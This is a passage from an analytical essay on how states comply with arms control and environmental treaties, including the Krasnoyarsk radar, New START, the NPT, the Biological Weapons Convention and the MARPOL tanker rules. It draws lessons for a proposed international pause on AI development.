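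The Soviet Union had a gap in its warning coverage to the north-east. A legal radar site such as Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose a more convenient one inland, near Krasnoyarsk. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet arms control experts whom Krepon quotes, say cost was the deciding factor. Moscow prepared a partly true cover story that the radar would track objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* suggests that Moscow should have asked the Americans for an exception.

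The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported that an American satellite photographed the construction on a routine pass. The United States raised the matter in the joint commission, and *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reports that American officials there asked Moscow to stop building. The Soviet side kept to its explanation, though some officials privately knew it was false. In an internal note from December 1986, since published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

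The Soviet leadership still hoped to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for concessions. George Washington University's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* is a November 1987 memorandum from six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They complained that the United States had put a similar radar in Greenland and was building another in Britain, though the treaty forbade such radars abroad. Washington replied that it was only modernising old ones. Moscow had already proposed several times that both sides mothball the disputed radars and drop their claims. The six now suggested stopping work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain and agreed to talks about its radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if neither side withdrew from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

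In July 1988, Moscow publicly made a version of that offer, proposing to dismantle the radar, which violated the treaty, if the United States promised to keep complying. Its chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, said that construction had stopped the previous October but still denied any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington refused, and at a review of the treaty in Geneva that August it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Washington also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

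Though publicly firm, American officials were privately looking for a settlement that Moscow could accept. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggests that the Soviets might dismantle the radar, salvage some of their investment for other uses, and join in a statement supporting the ABM Treaty. In October 1988, Gorbachev proposed resolving the dispute by turning the station into an international space research centre. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face".

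In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would dismantle the station unconditionally. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Demolition began in May 1990, about seven years after the satellite found the radar.

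### Why Moscow gave way

Chayes and Chayes use Krasnoyarsk as their leading example of jawboning, and much of the story fits. Nobody imposed sanctions, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. Both governments argued from the treaty's articles, even when Moscow was inventing its defence. That defence also failed to persuade the people most likely to accept it. Krepon lists prominent American supporters of arms control who publicly rejected it, among them Robert McNamara, George Kennan and the former negotiator Paul Warnke.

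But the managerial explanations of breach don't fit this case well. The rule on location was clear, and a state that could build a radar thirty storeys high did not lack basic capacity. Soviet leaders deliberately broke the treaty to save money and then lied about it. They apparently wanted a cheaper warning system rather than the national missile defence that American hardliners feared.

The enforcement school can point out that Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty and that Washington would not conclude one while the radar stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) describes the demolition as an attempt to clear the way for that treaty. Asia Times likewise credits the demolition to the persistence of two American administrations.

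The order of events favours this explanation. Five years of consultation after the discovery produced denials, counter-charges and conditional offers. Moscow dropped its conditions only after Washington had repeatedly refused to settle for less. Withholding a treaty that the other side wants counts as enforcement under Downs's broad definition, although no clause of the ABM Treaty provided for it.

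However, linkage worked only because Gorbachev wanted the new treaty. American protests had achieved nothing under his predecessors. Fear of American missile defences also seems unlikely to have forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig studied official Soviet documents and found that the American programme was not decisive in advancing the talks. A change of leader and of ideas probably mattered at least as much as American pressure. Downs and his co-authors concede that changes of this kind can do more than enforcement.

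The United States could also safely wait. The radar was unfinished, would have been easy to destroy in a war, and could not have defended the Soviet Union by itself. There was time for years of fruitless talks before a settlement. Under a pause, waiting that long might be fatal if the suspected breach were a secret training run that needed only months.

### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty ended because the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002, after giving notice, and not because of a violation. The United States had decided that the treaty no longer served its security. It had found the treaty's limit easy to accept in 1972, but by 2002 it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

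The INF Treaty ended after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russian officials denied that the missile could fly that far and called the dispute "technical". The Obama administration rejected this explanation but stayed in the treaty. The Trump administration announced in February 2019 that the United States would withdraw, and Russia followed. Krepon guesses that Russia's generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. If so, the depth of the treaty's cuts had caused resentment that lasted three decades. The American withdrawal did little to punish Russia, since it also freed Russia to deploy the missiles openly.

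New START broke down in stages. The two countries extended it in February 2021 for five years, the maximum it allowed. In 2022, Russia denied American inspectors the access the treaty required. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The following month, Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, according to *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov 2023). Washington called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures.

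Russia said it would still observe the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles, and the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, says both countries did. Critics emphasise Russia's violations. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, writes that Russia had been violating New START for years. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms agreements that Russia has violated under Putin.

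These accounts are compatible. Russia broke its verification duties but apparently stayed within the central limits. Nobody outside Russia could be as sure about the limits after 2022, because satellites can count missiles and bombers much more reliably than warheads. A single compliance rate for New START would hide the difference between the verification duties and the limits.

### What limits apply in late 2026

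Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited how many strategic weapons either country can deploy. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump initially called this a "good idea", but Liang reports that Washington never formally replied. On the day of expiry, Trump called for a new and "modernized" treaty instead. Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

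This promise is conditional, unverified and not binding. The United States has not made one like it. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had not spoken of a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to use its stored ones and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Мамров, *Гатилов*, 2026).

Some older safeguards survive. In June, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that the hotlines were working and that agreements on ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). These measures help prevent accidents but don't limit arsenals. In October, Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with Washington (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

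On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits and no timetable, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin himself said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

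### What sustained the restraint

Knox writes that limits had been in place since 1972, which would make nearly 54 years of restraint. But the legal record has gaps. The SALT I freeze lasted five years, the United States stopped observing the unratified SALT II in 1986, and START I took effect only in 1994. For part of this period, the two governments kept to limits that did not legally bind them, which was fairly easy while the limits allowed the weapons they wanted. Restraint that involved real reductions lasted about 38 years, from the INF Treaty to the end of New START.

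The treaties had no formal penalties, so penalties can't explain this record. Each side could see most of what the other was building and could match it, so a race would have been expensive and brought little advantage. Inspections gave both sides more confidence, and the prospect of further treaties gave them a reason to settle disputes. Russia apparently kept to the central limits even after inspections stopped, and it made its later promise conditional on American restraint.

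The treaties also balanced only two countries' forces. China refused to join the talks in 2020, and a 2024 American defence assessment projected that it would have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Weaver argued against extending the New START limits partly because the United States might soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength. Even if Russia was keeping to the limits, that no longer seemed enough reason for the United States to do the same.

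## Nuclear and biological weapons bans, with and without inspection

The strategic arms treaties limited two rivals with similar arsenals, while two other Cold War treaties require almost every state to do without a whole class of weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on international inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has none.

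### The unequal bargain

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give the weapons to anyone else or help others build them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other 186 parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they can share in civilian nuclear technology.

States accept such unequal terms mainly for their own security. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, explains that states without the bomb forgo it because they expect their peers to do the same, so that none suffers a major disadvantage. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm matters less to this core bargain. It is also much vaguer, with no deadline or numbers, so it is hard to tell when a nuclear power has broken it.

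Only the states without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear activities. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the declaration with what they find and use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. If the figures don't match or the state refuses access, the agency's 35-nation board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any of its permanent members, the same five nuclear powers, can veto them.

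### Why the compliance rate misleads

The IAEA's board has formally found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3 per cent of the NPT's parties without nuclear weapons, but the low rate is weak evidence of what the treaty can do, because most members never sought a bomb. Many lacked the money or had no enemy that would justify one, and others could rely on an ally's weapons.

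SWP counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970. The six cases of non-compliance are roughly a quarter of that number. The figure is crude because the group includes India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and because the six cases differed in seriousness. It is still a better guide to compliance with a pause than the 3 per cent figure, because the leading AI powers already want what a pause would forbid.

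Most of the states that considered nuclear weapons don't have them today, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not be the reason. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a selection problem in measuring the treaty's effect. One government joins because it has no interest in nuclear weapons. Another wants them but joins under pressure from its allies, then finds that inspections make a secret programme too risky. A third inherits the commitment from its predecessors and regrets it. All three appear in the data as members without weapons, but the treaty has constrained only the second and third. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

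Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its characteristics, and used that estimate to match members with similar non-members. Each observation was one country in one year. They then compared how often the matched countries pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. CSIS reports that the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

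The first figure is far too high for an ordinary country. Such predictions depend on what the model assumes about a state's other characteristics, so the nearly sixfold difference is more informative than either number. That difference is also the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrains its members. But governments that want a bomb hide that wish, so the matching may have missed it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. That is reassuring, but a secret wish for nuclear weapons could matter that much. Attempts to get the bomb are also so rare, and their start dates so uncertain, that reclassifying a few cases can change the results of such studies.

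### South Korea and Taiwan

Individual cases can show more directly why a government changed course. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from his country. He arranged to buy a French plant that could have produced material for a bomb. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the alliance and South Korea's civilian nuclear programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year.

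Taiwan had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 but still worked towards a weapons option. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop the most worrying work. It secretly resumed that work in the 1980s, until a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States in 1988 and Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

In both cases the United States applied pressure privately and did not have to impose formal sanctions. Chayes and Chayes could call this consultation, but it worked because each government relied on the United States for its defence and could not risk testing its threats. South Korea ratified the NPT as part of backing down, while in Taiwan the treaty alone had failed to stop the work. Bell and Anderson (2023) argue that American policy has helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945, but is losing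 its effect as the balance of power shifts and American politics polarises. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States or China, whose compliance would matter most under a pause.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad to keep Iraq from using it for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack made matters worse, because Saddam Hussein responded by committing far more people and money to a secret programme.

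IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities throughout the 1980s and found nothing seriously wrong. Some of the secret weapons work went on at a research centre they visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to almost anything. Until then, Iraq would have counted as compliant in any survey of NPT members.

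Under the old safeguards, inspectors checked whether a state's declaration was accurate and could easily miss what it left out. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states report much more about their nuclear industries and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice. But each state decides whether to accept it, so a government with something to hide can refuse. Iran, for example, signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it.

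Iraq opened up to weapons inspectors only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme while UN sanctions limited its ability to rebuild. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the invading governments set up to search for banned weapons, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. But Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and could not convince Washington that it had given up the bomb. A state has less reason to comply if it expects others to disbelieve it regardless, so inspections under an AI pause would have to confirm compliance as well as detect violations.

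### North Korea's breach and exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. Within months, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. The IAEA demanded to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the notice period ended.

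The United States considered air strikes in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, so it instead offered North Korea fuel oil and two civilian reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme under inspection. North Korea agreed, and the freeze held for about eight years. Then American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a separate, secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and completed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. As the former American official Christopher Ford recounts, it has since tested nuclear weapons several times and built missiles that can cross oceans.

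In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park argue that people who cite North Korea as proof that the NPT failed overlook how well the treaty and the IAEA exposed its nuclear programme. They have a good case, because inspectors raised the alarm about 13 years before the country's first nuclear test in 2006. The other parties had years to respond but could not agree on anything that would stop the programme. Aid slowed it, but neither exposure nor sanctions ended it, and nobody was prepared to use force.

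CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the NPT, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is an impressive record, although North Korea made some of its plutonium while it was a member. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. Every leading AI power would likewise already have an AI programme when a pause began.

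### Iran through late 2026

The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. A 2007 American intelligence estimate concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret facilities. If so, exposure only partly changed Iran's conduct, since the country kept enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations or, when more highly enriched, in bombs.

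In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Under a deal in 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted much closer inspection, and the council suspended the sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Sanctions alone had not stopped enrichment, but they gave other governments something they could offer to lift in return for limits and inspection.

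By June 2025, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, according to an EU statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. That month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its three known working enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled the arrangement two months later, after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

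A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) says the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive sanctions. Within days, Iran said it would not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025.

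The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance that month, and on 9 September voted 23 to 3 to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the council, so a response is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, says there is no technical obstacle. Iran's president offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider settlement.

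In November 2026 the IAEA still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Talks between Washington and Tehran were continuing quietly, but the chairman of an Iranian parliamentary committee said that members were ready to pass an urgent law on leaving the NPT, according to a 23 November report by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

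Force did far more damage to Iran's enrichment plants than sanctions had, but it also left the IAEA unable to say where the uranium is or how much remains. Other governments may also have drawn a lesson from the fact that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities Iran had declared and opened to inspectors. Any agreement that requires states to declare the location of sensitive sites also reveals those locations to potential attackers. The MIRI draft of a pause would require states to declare where their data centres are, and would allow military strikes as a last resort.

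### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference, in New York in April and May 2026, ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. On the last day, the conference's Vietnamese president, Do Hung Viet, had a short draft that many delegations would probably have accepted. The United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran refused to be named in the text, and Do withdrew the draft.

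SWP argues that the failure does not threaten the treaty. Most delegations wanted a document, even a weak one, and they defended the NPT in their closing speeches. Nearly all governments still want few nuclear-armed states, whatever they say about the five that the treaty recognises. The argument is convincing up to a point, because a conference document has little effect on whether anyone builds a bomb.

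The complaint about inequality is nonetheless justified, since New START has expired and China, Britain and France are all investing in their arsenals. The states without nuclear weapons have still mostly kept their commitment not to acquire them. According to SWP, the debate about acquiring them is liveliest among American allies that fear Russia or China and no longer trust American protection, and these are not the countries that complain most about the inequality. Insecurity therefore seems to give states a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons than unfairness does.

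### A ban without inspectors

The BWC's terms are fairer, since they forbid every party to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty allows work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, including vaccines and defence, so whether a laboratory's work breaks the treaty can depend on its purpose.

A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Council's permanent members can veto an investigation, and the most important violator during the treaty's first 17 years was one of them. Since the 1980s, parties have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't send one and nobody checks those that arrive.

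Joining the Biological Weapons Convention required very little of the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Most other members had no programme to give up. Negotiators could leave out inspections partly because few governments thought they were giving up anything valuable, and the Soviet Union would have resisted inspections anyway.

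### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors. While joining the treaty, it was building a much larger secret programme, some of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) gives a history of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled that officials told him the Americans were secretly doing the same. He stopped believing this after touring American sites in 1991.

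Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, the programme was a deliberate breach of a clear rule, which the managerial account doesn't explain well. The enforcement account fits much better, although the treaty had looked shallow. The treaty was deep for a government that still valued these weapons, and such a government had almost no chance of being caught. It also stood to gain from signing if the treaty kept its rivals from competing.

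The first public sign came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found this plausible. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson and colleagues were able to investigate on site. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military compound. The question took fifteen years to settle, but inspectors with access might have answered it in weeks.

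Defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately, but he denied that the programme existed. When American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, their hosts tried to mislead them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

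Exposure of the Soviet programme mattered, but action came only with a new leader and the end of the Soviet state. Afterwards, the United States paid for former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Russia agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US State Department has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Without inspections, outsiders have no good way to settle the dispute.

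### Why the verification protocol failed

Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programs persuaded many governments that the BWC needed a way to check compliance. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and face investigations if another party accused them of a violation.

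In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix its approach. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would endanger commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack without catching cheats. The drug and biotechnology industries also worried about commercial secrets. Weeks later, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty, so the United States may also have wanted to keep inspectors away from its own biodefence work. At the end of the year, it tried to end the negotiations.

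Other governments also had problems with the text. Several developing countries wanted looser export controls in return, and Russia had pressed for definitions that critics thought would create loopholes. But no protocol could have done much without the United States, and the talks never recovered.

The American objection had some merit. Iraq had shown how visits to declared sites could create false confidence, and a biological programme is easier to hide than a nuclear one. Still, the alternative was no inspection. Even imperfect visits would have forced a cheating state to maintain its cover story in front of experts, and an investigation at Sverdlovsk could have tested the Soviet cover story.

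### Why one ban has inspectors

*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) explains differences in monitoring by two conditions: whether governments want to protect the potential victims of a breach, and whether those victims can easily detect it themselves. When governments care but victims can't detect the breach in time, one would expect states to set up a central inspectorate, as they did for the NPT. The same conditions seem to hold for biological weapons, yet the BWC has no inspectorate. This is probably because the treaties differ in how much inspectors could find and what inspection would cost. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes large, specialised plants, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out. Much of the equipment for biological weapons is also used to make vaccines and medicines, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intend.

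Dai points out that states need information about breaches to manage them as well as to punish them. But she warns against copying the NPT's inspections into other treaties without asking whether the parties' incentives would support them. That caution applies to proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the NPT. The nuclear powers promoted safeguards that applied mainly to other states, but the United States rejected the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which would have opened American laboratories to inspection as well as foreign ones.

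## Oil tankers: rules on equipment instead of conduct

Oil pollution from tankers was also hard to police until governments changed what the rules required. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but captains routinely exceeded the limits. Later rules told owners how to build and equip their ships, and almost all of them obeyed. Both schools cite this case as evidence, because the later rules made violations easy to see and let ports detain ships that didn't comply.

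### Why captains discharged oil

After delivering its cargo, a tanker takes on seawater as ballast to sail safely while empty. Until the 1950s, crews put this water into dirty cargo tanks and washed out other tanks with more seawater. Ronald Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995) reports that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo stuck to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Captains pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

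Tankers discharged a million tons or more of oil a year in this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled. The oil killed seabirds and fouled beaches, though scientists disagreed about how much it harmed other marine life. Each shipowner saved money by dumping, while other people bore the damage. Countries with large shipping industries had little interest in stopping the dumping, and those that cared most about their coasts had little power over foreign ships.

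### Limits on discharges

Downs and colleagues, drawing on Mitchell's research, report that discharges from 1954 to 1978 ran from three to thirty times the legal limit under the 1954 convention on oil pollution. Its successor is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), whose oil rules took effect on 2 October 1983, according to Slovakia's legal database, Slov-Lex (2025). MARPOL also limits discharges, and Mitchell's description of its three limits suggests why such rules are hard to enforce.

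| Limit | How states can detect a breach | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in specially protected areas | Air and naval patrols | The state that detects it |
| At most 60 litres per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols | The state where the ship is registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on any ballast voyage | Inspection at the next loading port | Either of these states |

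To catch a ship discharging oil, a patrol has to be nearby when it happens. Its crew can see a slick but would struggle to tell whether the ship was releasing 50 litres a mile or 100. Even with good evidence, they may have to hand the case to the state where the ship is registered (the flag state). According to the US National Academies, a flag state's legal action generally takes precedence over anyone else's, unless that state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules. Many owners register their ships in countries they have no real connection to, and those countries have little reason to prosecute their customers.

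The limit for a whole voyage is much easier to check. It allows a tanker that carries 100,000 tons to discharge a little under 7 tons of oil, while about 400 tons are left in the tanks after unloading. A tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly broken the rule. But only the countries where tankers load can make this check, and the public pressure for regulation came mainly from the United States and Britain. People on a polluted beach could seldom tell which ship the oil came from, since it might have drifted many miles.

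Oil companies had helped propose these limits and supported them. Mitchell estimates that careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Captains probably still dumped so much because the people who did the extra work often weren't the ones who benefited from the saving. Oil companies owned the cargo and wanted independent shipowners to stop dumping it, but those shipowners had much less to gain.

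### Rules on tanks

In 1978 governments changed their approach and required tankers to carry particular equipment. One type was segregated ballast tanks, which hold only water and have pipes "completely separated from the cargo oil and fuel systems", according to the German flag administration, Deutsche Flagge. The crew can safely pump this ballast out anywhere because it never touches oil. The other was equipment for crude oil washing, in which the crew cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

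Mitchell puts the cost of the tanks at $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage. They also took up space that could have held cargo, and they gave the owner no economic benefit. Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea equally well for less money, and the objection had technical merit. These states accepted the tanks largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more.

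Owners still fitted the tanks. Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's finding that compliance was "almost perfect", despite strong incentives not to comply. Their general objection to good compliance records is that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. That objection is weak here, because owners had no commercial reason to spend $5 million on tanks for water.

The economist Guillaume Vuillemey finds that shipping firms have systematically organized themselves over recent decades to escape regulation and liability. For instance, they put each ship in a separate subsidiary, so that anyone who sues after an accident can recover very little.

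### Mitchell's explanation

In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell compares the two sets of rules. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners or captains strong economic reasons to cheat. He concludes that the difference in compliance must come from how governments designed the rules. This is better evidence than a comparison of separate treaties because it largely avoids the selection problem. The same states had accepted both sets of rules, so differences in who signed can't explain the difference in compliance.

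His first reason is that equipment is easier to see than a discharge. A discharge may be over in hours and leaves no trace on the ship, but a ballast tank stays for as long as the ship sails. An inspector can look for the tank in any port, or in the shipyard before the ship has carried any oil.

An owner would also struggle to leave out the tanks without help. A captain can discharge oil at night with only the crew knowing, but an owner who wants an illegal tanker has to find a shipyard willing to build it, and few yards can build the largest ones. A classification society, a private body that surveys ships against technical standards, then has to approve the tanker, and an insurer has to cover it. As the lawyer Vincent Power explains, insurers rely on these surveys, which have existed in some form for at least 250 years. None of these businesses gains much from helping an owner break the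 rule. Governments could use the existing survey system, and Mitchell lists the low burden this placed on them among the reasons for success.

A tanker that meets the rules gets an International Oil Pollution Prevention Certificate. Under the convention's text, as reproduced by Latvia's legal database Likumi.lv, parties accept each other's certificates. A port inspector normally checks only that the ship has a valid certificate, and looks further if there are clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match it. Ordinary inspections are therefore quick, and surveyors do most of the expert work earlier, when they examine the ship.

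If a ship fails inspection, the port can refuse to do business with it or detain it until it no longer threatens the marine environment. Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's estimate that a day's detention cost a tanker's operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine. The port state can act without the flag state's help. Needing that help is the main obstacle to prosecuting discharges on the open sea.

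The threat of detention worked because it lasted as long as the ship lacked segregated ballast tanks. A port could hold the ship until its owner dealt with the problem, every other port in the system could do the same, and a tanker that can't enter port earns nothing. A few days' detention would not have been enough by itself, because at $20,000 a day, an owner would have to lose 250 days of business to match the $5 million saved by leaving out the tanks. Owners also had to plan ahead, because a large tanker delivered without the tanks in 1980 could operate for three years before the oil rules took effect, but foreign inspectors could then stop it for the rest of its working life.

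### What each school can claim

Managerial writers see the tanker case as a success of good design. Governments stopped trying to catch captains breaking the rules and chose a rule that made compliance visible and most violations impractical. Governments did not need to punish one another, and few owners needed punishing, because nearly all tankers had the required equipment.

Downs and colleagues reply that visibility mattered because ports could act on what they saw. They quote Mitchell's statement that the equipment rules provided "far more potent sanctions" than the discharge limits did. On their reading, an owner fitted the tanks because a ship without a certificate could lose access to ports.

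Mitchell's position has elements of both views. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, he doubts that states will respond to a breach by breaking the treaty themselves, partly because doing so hurts compliant parties and may barely affect the offender. Detention avoids this problem because it affects only a single ship. In *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, Mitchell (1994) writes that the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". This coercion is very different from the consultation that Chayes and Chayes recommend, but it also differs from penalizing an owner after a violation. Mitchell (1994), in *Intentional oil pollution at sea*, treats deterrence and coerced compliance as separate models of enforcement.

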